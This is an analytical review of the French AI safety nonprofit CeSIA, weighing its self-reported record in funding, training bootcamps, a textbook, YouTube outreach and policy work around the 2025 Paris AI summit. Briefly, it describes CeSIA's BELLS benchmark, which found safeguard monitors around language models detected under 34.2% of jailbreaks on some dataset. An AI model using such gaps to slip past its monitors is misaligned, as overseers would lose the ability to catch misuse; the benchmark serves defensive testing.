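# How CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, has reviewed its first years

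## What is CeSIA, and where does it report on its own work?

CeSIA (pronounced "seez-ya"), the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA or French Center for AI Safety, is a nonprofit in Paris. It teaches AI safety, advises governments on AI policy and campaigns for international limits on dangerous AI. AI safety here means keeping advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or because people lose control of them.

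CeSIA started in 2024 and grew out of EffiSciences, an association that French students founded in January 2022. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, headed the AI safety unit at EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024. Before that, according to his 2026 CV, he earned a master's degree in applied mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay and spent a year as chief technology officer of a startup. The other founders came from the same circle. Florent Berthet, who runs operations, had been executive director of EffiSciences and had earlier co-founded EA France, a French effective altruism organisation. Manuel Bimich, the first head of strategy, had worked with the AI unit since its early days. A fourth co-founder, Alexandre Variengien, was to be head of research, but by the end of 2024 CeSIA listed him as an outside collaborator.

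CeSIA has given two dates for its creation. It wrote "March 2024" in an announcement posted before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but in an earlier funding application it wrote that EffiSciences had established it in May 2024. It explained neither date. They may mark different steps in a gradual separation from EffiSciences, since Berthet was still telling a donor under that application to give through EffiSciences. EffiSciences was CeSIA's legal home until CeSIA could register as its own nonprofit.

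The blurred boundary between CeSIA and EffiSciences matters more than the two-month difference, because CeSIA counts earlier EffiSciences work in its own record. In the announcement, it wrote, "We began our work by creating the ML4Good bootcamps", a training programme that started in 2022. To its credit, it added further down that most of the other achievements on the page came from the previous six months.

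### The mission and the argument behind it

In 2024 CeSIA gave its mission as "fostering a culture of AI safety" through education and information. Its argument starts from a statement in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI that the decisions of societies and governments will determine how AI turns out. CeSIA added that many developers and policymakers and most of the public are unaware of the catastrophic risks. If both are true, technical research is not enough, because someone has to adopt or require the safeguards that researchers invent, and the people who could do so don't yet see the need. CeSIA concluded that AI safety is fundamentally "a coordination problem", and that improving public and political understanding would remove a bigger obstacle than further technical research would.

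France looked like a good place to try. It was about to host the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings, after Bletchley and Seoul. Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and OpenAI had research centres or offices there. The French government had also expressed strong reservations about the EU's AI Act during the negotiations, and it favoured open-source AI, which CeSIA feared would give more people the means to misuse AI.

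CeSIA's technical research also served its mission of persuasion. CeSIA said it did such research because it creates "new narratives" for talks about AI risk. Its main project was BELLS, a benchmark that tests the monitoring systems placed around a language model instead of the model itself. Each system tested detected fewer than 34.2% of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) on at least one dataset.

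This reasoning has a gap, because education can remove ignorance but not bad incentives. A company can understand the danger and still race, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. By May 2026 CeSIA had put incentives at the centre of its argument, which was still about coordination but called more for rules than for education. Its recruitment post *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* compared AI companies to the banks before the financial crisis. The post set CeSIA the goal of helping to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones within 18 months, "so that no individual company has to choose between caution and survival".

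### Where CeSIA reviews itself

CeSIA does not appear to have published a stand-alone annual report. Some organisations in the field do, including GovAI, which researches AI governance and trains people to work on it, and which published one for 2025. Annual reports are also self-written, and GovAI described 2025 in its report as its most productive research year yet. But each report covers a fixed period, so readers can compare one year's plans with the next year's results.

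CeSIA describes itself in several texts that it wrote for other purposes. The earliest is its 2024 application to donors for first-year funding, posted on Manifund, a website where charitable projects publicly ask for money and readers can comment. Around the end of 2024, CeSIA posted an announcement on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read, to introduce itself to peers and find collaborators.

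Two narrower requests to donors followed on Manifund in 2025. CeSIA's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* was for advising YouTubers, and the *AI Safety Atlas* page was for CeSIA's free online textbook. In December 2025, CeSIA published *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a request for money to follow up the Global Call for AI Red Lines, its appeal to governments to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI. Segerie's 2026 CV mixes CeSIA's results with his own, as one would expect from the head of a small nonprofit. The May 2026 recruitment post has a few lines about achievements, meant to attract applicants.

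CeSIA also publishes a newsletter on Substack for general readers. It asks them for nothing and contains hardly any self-assessment. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, the issue that followed the Delhi AI summit of February 2026, ends with a section on the life of the organisation, whose two items are a workshop that CeSIA co-hosted and a talk by a staff member. In the July issue, *Attachez vos ceintures*, the news was an open letter to the president of the European Commission. In both issues, CeSIA reports what it did that month without assessing whether it worked.

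Most of the record is therefore fundraising text, which is a weak kind of review. The writer benefits from impressing the reader, chooses which results to mention, and doesn't have to revisit targets the organisation missed. For example, the December 2025 proposal quotes Jérôme Barbier, an expert in technology diplomacy, who judged that CeSIA's plan at the UN had "a significant chance of success" given adequate resources. Further down, the same page lists Barbier among CeSIA's advisers and partners, and a year earlier CeSIA had named him as a policy analyst on its starting team, so his opinion, though it may well be right, is not independent.

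Segerie calls himself an "OECD AI Expert" in his CV, but the OECD's profile page, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*, lists him as an "Observer" in its expert network. The profile is undated, so it may be old.

I would still use the applications, if only because Manifund's format encourages candour. Applicants have to say how their project might fail, and strangers can question them in the comments. The applications contain CeSIA's frankest remarks about itself, including an admission that its most successful YouTube collaboration owed something to luck.

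In the 2024 application, CeSIA wrote that its team had reached more than 1,000 students in two years and oriented more than 30 people towards careers in AI safety. The 1,000 students are an output, which is something an organisation produced, such as a course or an event. The 30 careers are closer to an outcome, which is what changed as a result, if those people did go on to such work. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. Here it would be the number of those 30 people who would otherwise have done something else. CeSIA did not estimate this number in the application.

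In its announcement, CeSIA promised to "maximize our counterfactual impact" and to publish further articles on how it reasons about counterfactuals and evaluates its projects quantitatively. The closest thing to such an evaluation in its later funding texts is a forecast that advising YouTubers would cost about one US cent per view, which estimates the cost of an output rather than its counterfactual impact.

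CeSIA is not alone in this. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS and was the main early funder of CeSIA's textbook, commented on Manifund that he wanted more public impact analysis of AI safety organisations and knew of very little.

### The money

The 2024 application has the only full budget that CeSIA has put before the public in these texts. It covers twelve months:

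| Budget line | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $212,000 | Six full-time equivalents: five full-time staff and two part-time |
| Programmes | $74,000 | $50,000 for research grants and internships, $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops |
| General expenses | $52,000 | Offices, subscriptions, equipment, transport, computing |

The total is $338,000, and the salary line averages about $35,000 per full-time post. CeSIA had already raised $150,000, enough to fund the heads of research and policy and half of the executive director's post. That left about $188,000 to raise.

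In the announcement a few months later, CeSIA thanked Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation that it did not name. The EU's Erasmus+ programme had paid for some of the bootcamps, and Kidd had paid for most of the textbook. Some grants were unrestricted and others were tied to projects. CeSIA did not state the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depended on any one funder.

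Manifund seems to have been an awkward way to raise money. Nathan Metzger, who wanted to support the 2024 application, complained of its high minimum, short deadline and low visibility, and said he had been unable to give through Manifund. Another reader, Anton Makiievskyi, commented under the YouTube application, offering to fund the project if CeSIA would reopen it. The December 2025 proposal had raised $0 of its $150,000 minimum nine days before it closed.

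On 9 December 2025 Longview, which advises donors on where to give, recommended CeSIA for a grant of $2 million over two years. That is about three times CeSIA's 2024 budget each year. CeSIA noted that this was "only a recommendation" and that it had not yet received any money. No later public statement confirms that the grant was paid. CeSIA advertised three jobs in May 2026, which would be consistent with it having received the money, but other funders could have covered them. When Manifund asked how much CeSIA had raised in the previous twelve months, CeSIA mentioned only the recommendation, so its 2025 income is also unknown.

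### Too many things at once?

In the comments on CeSIA's 2024 application, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that advocacy, research and field-building (bringing people into AI safety and training them) "seem like very different things" for such a small, new group. He asked why CeSIA had chosen to do all three and how worried it was about being spread too thin.

Berthet agreed that the point was fair and that CeSIA might have to narrow its work later. For the time being, he preferred to try several approaches and see which had the most impact. He argued that the activities supported one another: teaching brought in volunteers, of whom CeSIA had more than 15, and technical projects helped it gain access to public institutions. He also thought each activity took less effort than it appeared to. The teaching pipeline already ran well after two years at EffiSciences,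 and BELLS needed only a few people. Public awareness work took one staff member about half-time, plus three or four volunteers. CeSIA had not started policy advocacy proper and was still recruiting someone to do it.

It is a reasonable answer for an organisation a few months old. But Berthet said CeSIA would cut back "if we feel spread too thin", without saying what result, by what date, would lead it to drop something.

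CeSIA then grew before narrowing its focus. In the announcement, it described four areas of work (academic field-building, AI governance, technical research and public outreach) and a team of 8 employees and 3 freelancers. The accompanying list of starting members has 13 names, so the team's size depends on who counts as staff. One of the 13, Jonathan Claybrough, also sat on the five-member board. CeSIA repeated that it might narrow its focus. The worry about doing too much came up again in the 2025 application for the textbook: "If we try to do everything, we risk doing nothing well enough to matter." The textbook project had one full-time worker, with plans for videos, translations and a teaching programme.

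In his 2026 CV Segerie describes a 7-person team with three tracks: France, Europe and International. The earlier list sorts the work by type, while this one sorts it by level of government, so the two don't match exactly. But all three tracks concern policy, and none is dedicated to teaching or technical research. ML4Good had by then moved to a separate organisation. The newsletter's description of CeSIA changed in the same direction. In late 2025, CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* described the organisation as a nonprofit devoted to training, research and information. By February 2026 the newsletter described it as an independent think tank working to prevent major AI risks.

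CeSIA has only partly narrowed its focus, as Segerie still teaches the university course and directs the textbook's content. CeSIA also didn't publish the comparison of results that Berthet's answer implied, so an outsider can't tell whether it moved towards policy because that work had proved the most effective, because the summit and the red lines campaign created opportunities, or because funders preferred it.

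CeSIA has found it hard to hire the people it needs for its new focus. In 2024 it had already warned donors that few candidates had both AI expertise and political connections. In May 2026 it advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for a head of policy analysis, at €55,000 to €70,000 a year. The same post was on the board again in late August, at €60,000 to €80,000, with a deadline of 30 September.

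## What did its teaching and public outreach achieve?

CeSIA inherited its teaching from EffiSciences. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet posted the frankest account of that teaching, *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, on LessWrong in June 2023, before CeSIA existed. They reported that the unit had reached 700 students in one year, 30 of whom were already turning towards careers in AI safety research or field-building. They also reviewed each activity and said which had disappointed them.

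### What EffiSciences learned in its first year

| Activity | People | What came of it | The organisers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamps (2) | 36 | 16 "highly involved" | Best programme so far |
| Turing Seminar (3 courses) | 40 | 5 wanted further training, 2 would teach the course | Inefficient at engaging people, good for credibility |
| One-day trainings (3) | 45 | No figure | Cheap and promising |
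| EffiSciences hackathons (2) | About 150 | 3 highly involved | Too much time and money for the result |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact | Not very successful with students |
| Self-study groups (4) | 20 | No figure | Did not work |

The activities with the biggest audiences retained the fewest people. About 44% of bootcamp participants became highly involved, against 2% at the hackathons. Some of that gap is selection, since a student who gives up ten days is probably keener than one who attends a talk. The bootcamps' advantage is also smaller per euro spent, at about two times instead of twenty. The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each highly involved person. The bootcamps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each of the 16 who became highly involved.

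The self-study groups failed because those that met online had trouble finding a time and soon stopped meeting, some members lost motivation once they were on their own, and nobody asked for the help on offer. Dana and colleagues recommended a minimum weekly curriculum, weekly meetings and a session with a mentor at least every three weeks. Their own Friday meetings at ENS Ulm, where people heard a talk, discussed it and then worked side by side, had grown from a couple of people to about 15.

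They compared programmes using one measure, the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", which was their estimate of the extra full-time work people would do on AI safety in the coming months because of EffiSciences. Two people who each gave half their week because of a bootcamp would count as one. The two bootcamps scored 7.4, and the unit's work as a whole scored 23, spread over 43 people.

That is the right thing to measure, but the numbers are uncertain because they are the organisers' own forecasts, and the organisers did not explain how they judged what each person would otherwise have done. "Work" included studying and writing blog posts. Dana and colleagues noted in a footnote that the total of 23 also counts the organisers who founded the unit, for the AI safety work they would not have done had they not created it.

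Their main advice to other field-builders was to "optimize for a very small number of people", because only exceptionally bright or motivated students would get through the many steps into the field. They also told organisers to keep improving their own technical skills, to give newcomers a real project instead of vague further study, and to be open about their uncertainties. They wrote that the existing routes into research were "clogged" and that students they had trained often couldn't find a first internship. If they were right, the number of students reached is a very weak measure of impact, yet CeSIA has led its applications with that kind of number ever since.

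### ML4Good

ML4Good started as a shorter, cheaper version of MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley. Two teachers took 16 to 20 trainees to a rented lodge in the countryside for ten days. The trainees programmed for about seven hours a day, starting with the basics of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, then building a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch. They also learned the basics of reinforcement learning and of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. They spent the evenings on AI safety readings and talks, and the last days on small projects. The organisers kept the camp short because they thought its value came mostly from "kickstarting" people, meaning convincing them that they could do useful work within two years.

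Other groups copied the format quickly. Participants in the first camp set up a group in Lausanne that ran its own camp in February 2023, and EffiSciences helped organisers in Germany do the same. By the time it advertised its Colombian camp, ML4Good had also run camps in the UK and Brazil. The listing *Spring '26 bootcamps* added camps in South Africa and Canada.

In late 2024 CeSIA announced that a dedicated organisation would take over ML4Good and run ten camps a year. ML4Good already had some funding from Erasmus+, the EU's education and exchange scheme. In an interview that seems to date from 2025, Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, told Gaspar there would be 12 camps that year with about 20 participants each. The total, about 240 people, is close to the 250 a year that CeSIA has cited elsewhere.

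The camps have grown in number and changed in format. ML4Good (2026) now advertises eight days instead of ten, with separate tracks for technical people and for governance and strategy. Tuition, food and lodging are free, but applicants should already have taken a first step into AI safety, such as a course. Oliveira said the organisation was recruiting more working professionals, partly because they are easier to place in jobs. An average camp cost about €30,000, with salaries the largest expense. The cost per participant was €1,500, up from €900 in 2023.

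Segerie writes in his 2026 CV that others have replicated the programme more than 20 times, and this claim holds up. CeSIA labelled the Brazilian camp of July 2024 as the ninth, so the total had passed 20 by the end of 2025 if all 12 camps planned for that year took place. An older count on his homepage gives only six camps, but he has evidently not updated it.

### How many careers did it change?

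The CV also gives a 98% recommendation rate. This is plausible, as CeSIA reported in 2024 that participants scored the camp above 9 out of 10 on whether they would recommend it. A newcomer who attended the German camp that year wrote in *Reflections on ML4Good* that the experience was "invaluable" for someone who needed contacts, technical skills and an idea of what jobs existed. But satisfaction scores don't show whether the camp changed anyone's career. Some participants may have enjoyed it and returned to the same job, and others may have been heading for AI safety anyway.

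Many ML4Good participants might well have found another route into the field, because the program selects people who are already motivated to enter it. Oliveira described 130 to 150 applications per round, about 40 interviews and 20 places, with motivation and future plans counting for more than technical background.

ML4Good could use the same procedure for a fairly good test of its impact. It turns down about 20 people per round after interviewing them, and could compare their careers two years later with those of the 20 it accepted. The accepted group would still be somewhat stronger, but the comparison would be far more informative than a recommendation rate. Participants already agree to fill in surveys after the camp to help measure impact. ML4Good does not appear to have published career results from these surveys, and Oliveira said there was "not a lot of follow-up" beyond meetups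 and updates.

Without such a study, outsiders have only the totals that the organisers have given over the years:

- In June 2023, EffiSciences reported 700 students and 30 people turning towards AI safety careers, or about 4%.
- In its 2024 application, CeSIA reported more than 1,000 students and "more than 30" careers, or about 3%.
- In his 2026 CV, Segerie wrote that "hundreds of professionals" had moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good.

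CeSIA's count of students rose by about 300 between 2023 and 2024, but its count of resulting careers barely changed. CeSIA probably updated only the student count, since ML4Good was expanding in that period and CeSIA referred donors to the 2023 post for details. The other possibility is that the additional students produced almost no new careers.

The jump to "hundreds" of career changes is harder to accept, and Segerie cites no survey to support it. Nine camps by mid-2024, 12 in 2025 and a few in early 2026 would have trained between 400 and 500 people. If "hundreds" means at least 200, nearly half of them would have had to change careers, or fewer if the university courses account for some of the changes. That is close to the 44% of early participants whom EffiSciences called highly involved. So the claim is possible, but only if that rate held while the programme grew more than tenfold,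 and if a "career" can include the studying and blogging that counted as involvement in 2023.

Some alumni have ended up in relevant jobs. Segerie lists the EU AI Office, Mistral and Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation LawZero among their employers, and ML4Good lists the UK's AI safety institute and the European Commission, but neither says how many alumni took such jobs.

The best outside evidence is that a major funder increased its support. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* grant page records $140,382 for the bootcamps. Good Ventures reports a later grant of £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years, following support in January 2025. A funder that sees internal data and then gives several times as much was presumably satisfied with what it saw, though it may also have wanted more people in the field. Neither page reports how many participants changed careers.

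### The university course and the textbook

The Turing Seminar is an accredited course of ten two-hour sessions. In its early form, it covered what current AI systems could do, then how they might cause harm, and finally interpretability. Segerie taught it at ENS Ulm and in the MVA, a master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay that many of France's future AI researchers attend. Enrolment has grown from 40 in the first year to about 100 a year.

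The organisers admitted in 2023 that the seminar had not been an efficient way to engage people, partly because top students wanted internships in France and there were none in AI safety. They still valued it because it gave them credibility with universities and proved that some of the subject was mature enough to teach. I find that reasonable, though credibility is hard to check.

CeSIA has become more certain over time that the course was a first. In 2024 it called the seminar the only accredited course of its kind in France, "and the first one in continental Europe since 2022?" By 2026 Segerie's CV called it the first in the EU, without the question mark. Neither text cites a search of other universities' courses.

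The AI Safety Atlas grew out of this teaching. According to the first application for it on Manifund, AI safety courses relied on links to blog posts and papers that differed in depth and style. The Atlas replaces these with one continuous text of more than 600 pages in nine chapters, from AI capabilities and risks through governance to technical subjects such as interpretability. Its main author, Markov Grey, had written scripts for AI safety videos.

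In its 2025 Manifund application, CeSIA wrote that more than 400 students had used the Atlas in six months, and that adoption had been "largely organic", with course organisers choosing it on merit. Its breakdown only partly supports this. ML4Good accounted for 250 students a year, the two ENS courses for about 100 a year, the online programme AI Safety Collab for about 80, and a student group at the University of British Columbia for 30 to 50. About three-quarters of the students were therefore in programmes that Segerie had founded or taught. The two largest figures are also annual, so 400 in six months looks high.

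Outside use seems to have grown since. The AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* page lists at least 300 students at AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025, and more than 1,000 students in total. It also lists 7,300 independent readers, but that figure is a yearly projection from web traffic. The student total counts people whose courses used the book, and how much of it they read is unknown.

CeSIA told donors that readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7, both below its target of 4.5 for understanding and willingness to recommend. It also acknowledged that early chapters did too little to connect ideas, that the text could go out of date faster than one full-time worker could revise it, and that a long text might be the wrong medium.

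Teachers who commented were mostly enthusiastic. Josh Thorsteinson, who organised the UBC course, called the Atlas the right choice for it, and Camille Berger, who had co-led the Turing Seminar, said classes relied mostly on the discussion guide. The most useful comment came from Alejandro Acelas, who had watched a talk based on the chapter on risks. Acelas liked the talk but noticed that it left out caveats about two biosecurity studies. The AI's plans in one study contained errors that would have made them fail, and the students in the other had a world-renowned expert advising them. Both omissions made the danger look greater.

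### YouTube and the op-ed

CeSIA's largest audience came from a single video. In 2024 it wrote that it had "collaborated/advised/gave interviews" with nine French YouTubers, which could include minor contact. In its 2025 funding request to expand this work, CeSIA described only two cases in detail. It spent about 20 hours with the YouTuber Ego, checking facts, sharpening arguments and suggesting angles, and the video passed 4 million views. It spent about 10 hours with IA Mania, whose video got 25,000.

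When the Ego video had 3 million views, CeSIA claimed that it had reached "almost 10%" of French YouTube users. CeSIA's reasoning was that half the French population watches YouTube. Half of France's roughly 68 million people is 34 million, and 3 million is about 9% of that.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every view as a different person in France. Some people watch a video twice, and a video in French also has an audience in Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec and Africa. If, for illustration, each viewer watched 1.2 times on average and a quarter of viewers lived outside France, the video would have reached about 1.9 million people in France, or between 5% and 6% of the country's YouTube users. Ego's channel statistics would give a better basis for this estimate, but CeSIA did not cite them. Even 5% would be a remarkable audience for a video about AI risk.

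It is unclear how much of that audience CeSIA can take credit for, since the viewers came for Ego, who might well have made a video on AI without its help. CeSIA did influence the video's content. It says, for example, that it steered the script away from a message so gloomy that it would have left viewers paralysed. Whether the video changed viewers' minds is unknown, though there are anecdotes about its effect. Clément Dumas, who gave an AI safety talk at his university, commented that many of the students had seen the video and already knew the basics.

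CeSIA also reported that TF1, France's main television channel, had asked it for an internal presentation after the video came out. Segerie's CV lists an appearance "on TF1", with "Innovation Days" in brackets. If that is the same event, it was a talk to TF1 staff, not a broadcast.

The 2025 proposal made more allowance for luck than the 10% claim had. CeSIA asked for up to $36,000 to pay one person for six months, or about 900 hours of work. It estimated a 50% chance of more than 2 million views, a 25% chance of more than 4 million and a 10% chance of more than 10 million. Its median forecast was about half the views it had got from its first 100 hours of work, for nine times the hours. It also expected about one video in six to fall below its own standards of accuracy and nuance, because the creators would have the final say.

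CeSIA's estimate of one cent per view was generous because it divided the budget by the average of 3 to 4 million views, and a small chance of a huge hit raises that average. At the median of 2 million views, the cost is nearly two cents. CeSIA compared its figure with four cents for the science channel Kurzgesagt, whose videos Open Philanthropy had sponsored. But a sponsor may pay for a video that would not otherwise exist, while an adviser like CeSIA improves one that probably would, so a view is not worth the same in both cases.

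It isn't clear whether the pilot ever ran. CeSIA thanked Makiievskyi for offering to fund it, but a copy of CeSIA's project page on Manifund's development site lists the project as not funded, with $0 raised. CeSIA had promised to test different creators, messages and formats and to report the findings, but no such report seems to have appeared.

The op-ed was a smaller effort. It appeared in a major French newspaper in 2024 under a title that translates as "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". In the same announcement, CeSIA described it first as an op-ed "with Yoshua Bengio", one of the pioneers of modern AI, and later as one "supported by" him. The phrase "supported by" also appears in the donor application, which suggests that he backed the text but did not write it.

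## What did its policy work achieve around the Paris summit and in the EU?

CeSIA turned to policy work in 2024, less than a year before the AI Action Summit. It began with a series of round tables, the Turing Dialogues, held with the OECD, Mistral AI, Mozilla, the Canadian research institute Mila and several French public bodies. These included the data protection regulator CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national metrology laboratory, LNE. The series continued into early 2025 as an official side event of the summit. CeSIA also presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations.

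The guest list was impressive for such a new group. It included a company that would have to obey AI rules and agencies that might help to enforce them. CeSIA had told donors that the round tables were also meant to keep the debate about AI from polarising. It saw signs in France of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, which mostly deals with present harms such as discrimination, so it invited people from both sides.

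But CeSIA named only the organisations that took part, not the people they sent, so outsiders can't tell how senior Mistral's representatives were. It also didn't report that any participant did anything differently afterwards.

### Eleven citations

*Citizens and Experts Unite*, by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, describes a public consultation held in preparation for the summit. The consultation reached over 10,000 citizens, and The Future Society gathered the views of more than 200 experts for it. CeSIA submitted a contribution and says the final report cited it 11 times.

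Only CeSIA and Segerie give that number, and The Future Society's summary doesn't name individual contributors. The number is probably right, since anyone with the full report can check it. But a citation can be anything from an adopted proposal to a name in a footnote.

CeSIA has not named a recommendation that came from its own submission, but another contributor, OpenMined, says its submission inspired four. The nonprofit, which works on ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data, listed them in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*. One was a report card on whether AI companies keep their promises, which does appear in The Future Society's summary.

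The governments then set aside most of the report's safety proposals. The summit's final statement contains neither the company report card nor the clear thresholds for oversight that the experts had wanted. The experts had more success with their proposals on work, where they had asked for an international task force on labour market disruption and the governments agreed to a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

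### The symposium and the side event

CeSIA also co-organised an AI safety symposium in Paris. The speakers were Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dan Nechita, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament. CeSIA reported that the whole panel was interested in red lines, the idea behind its later Global Call, though such agreement is not very surprising at an AI safety symposium. Segerie lists the event in his CV under the February 2025 summit, but the announcement CeSIA posted before the summit already described it as past.

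On 11 February, while heads of state met for the summit's plenary session, CeSIA held an official side event at the Sorbonne on the role of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. CeSIA argued in the invitation that these institutes combine technical expertise with a place in government, so their international network could build a scientific consensus on risks and bring it into policy debates. Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* credits CeSIA with the initiative. It lists the UK institute as a participant and marks the French institute and the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as "subject to change".

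Segerie gives a different list of partners: GovAI, the UN and METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own. They may have joined later, or he may mean another event. None of these texts gives the attendance. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) page announced more than 100 events on the margins of the summit that day, so this one had plenty of competition.

### What came out of the summit

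Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full. Only one of its short paragraphs deals mainly with safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised more work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They made no new commitment on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

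At the Seoul summit, AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Many kept the promise, but none presented its framework in Paris, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an assessment from the Washington think tank CSIS. They showed new products instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations hastily arranged their own safety sessions in hotels around Paris.

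Some of the summit's harshest critics had ties to CeSIA. Siméon Campos, who co-founded EffiSciences and advises CeSIA, co-wrote RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, which called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management". Russell, who had spoken at CeSIA's symposium, said the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. But people with no apparent link to CeSIA made similar judgments. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, found "no substantial commitments to AI safety" in the declaration. Davies (2025) reported in Euronews's *'Devoid of any meaning'* that experts at the summit were calling it a missed opportunity.

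### The French case for a wider agenda

The French government wanted a different kind of summit from the start, and the Foreign Ministry gave three objectives: wide access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. "Trust in AI" was one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and governance. In the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, France argued for AI that serves everyone and preserves national sovereignty.

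There is a good argument for a broader agenda. Bletchley was limited to 100 people representing 30 countries, mostly those with advanced AI industries, whereas Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Governments with no AI companies of their own still have to deal with AI's effects on jobs and electricity demand. Torchio called Macron's ambitions for a broader agenda "commendable" despite criticising the outcome.

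Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats, though they also thought the summit was a missed opportunity. MacCarthy, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, also welcomed this shift but still wanted public institutions to test AI models and keep companies working on foreseeable risks. CeSIA had devoted its side event to these same institutions, so the two camps had more in common than that title suggests.

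The French state had also acknowledged safety concerns on paper. In a memo before the summit, the French Foreign Ministry mentioned "the most extreme risks" alongside deepfakes and fraud, and called for an ambitious international response to both kinds of risk. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes months of work on AI and cybersecurity that the agency presented in the summit's official programme. The summit's broad agenda explains why safety got less time than at Bletchley, but not why governments agreed on nothing new about the extreme risks the ministry had raised.

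### Did CeSIA's failure scenario come true?

In its 2024 application, CeSIA warned that it might have too little influence on the debate, and that France might then take positions that undermine international coordination. It thought the likely causes included resistance from AI companies and policymakers, for ideological reasons or because of "bad economic incentives".

CeSIA's account of the causes was largely right. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Transformer complained of endless promotion of French startups, above all Mistral, which a former French digital minister had co-founded. As for ideology, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

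The outcome CeSIA feared also came about, at least for safety. France took over a process that governments had built to deal with extreme risks and used it for other purposes. The British government refused to sign the summit statement, partly because it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". A stronger text on safety might have persuaded Britain to sign. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because this one had produced so little.

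The United States also refused to sign, but France deserves less of the blame for that. According to press reports cited in Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, the US had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the UN. The final text leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two, so France was willing to defy the US on those. Bouverot's remark suggests that France didn't need much persuading to leave out existential risk.

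Coordination in general went better than in CeSIA's scenario. China signed, and far more countries took part than before. Ó hÉigeartaigh commended France for bringing both the US and China to the discussions. The summits also continued, with Delhi hosting the next one in 2026, and governments have announced hosts through 2028.

CeSIA can't fairly be blamed for all this. An organisation with eight employees could hardly have talked a president out of a €109 billion showcase, and much older groups did no better. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-standing researcher in the field, admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. Still, the summit shows how little influence access can bring. CeSIA had met the regulators, contributed to the consultation and obtained an official side event, but the governments' statement would probably have been the same without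 its involvement.

CeSIA does not appear to have published its own assessment of the Paris summit. In his CV, Segerie lists the symposium, the side event and the 11 citations as achievements but doesn't mention what the governments decided. CeSIA was blunter about the Delhi summit a year later. It headlined its newsletter "seven chakras and zero constraint for AI", referring to the seven "chakras", or pillars, of the Delhi declaration.

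CeSIA researcher Charles Martinet considered the summit's structural weakness before it took place. He was a lead author of *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues), a January 2025 memo written with Oxford's AI governance group. Campos and his co-author credit a recent Oxford report, probably this one, with the idea of splitting future summits into two tracks, one of them for frontier AI. In a follow-up of the same title, published by the Oxford Martin School a year later, the researchers found that the series still depended on "host-driven agendas" and an ad hoc secretariat. This was true of Paris, where the host could change the subject and nobody could hold it to what had been planned in Seoul.

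CeSIA later worked on risk thresholds, which the Paris summit had left out. In March 2026 it co-organised a workshop in London with the research organisation FAR.AI, where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

### BELLS and the French institute

CeSIA did its technical work partly to gain access to public institutions, as Berthet had told Nanda. Its main technical project was BELLS, a benchmark of the safeguards that monitor language models. It includes kinds of problems that developers had not trained the safeguards on.

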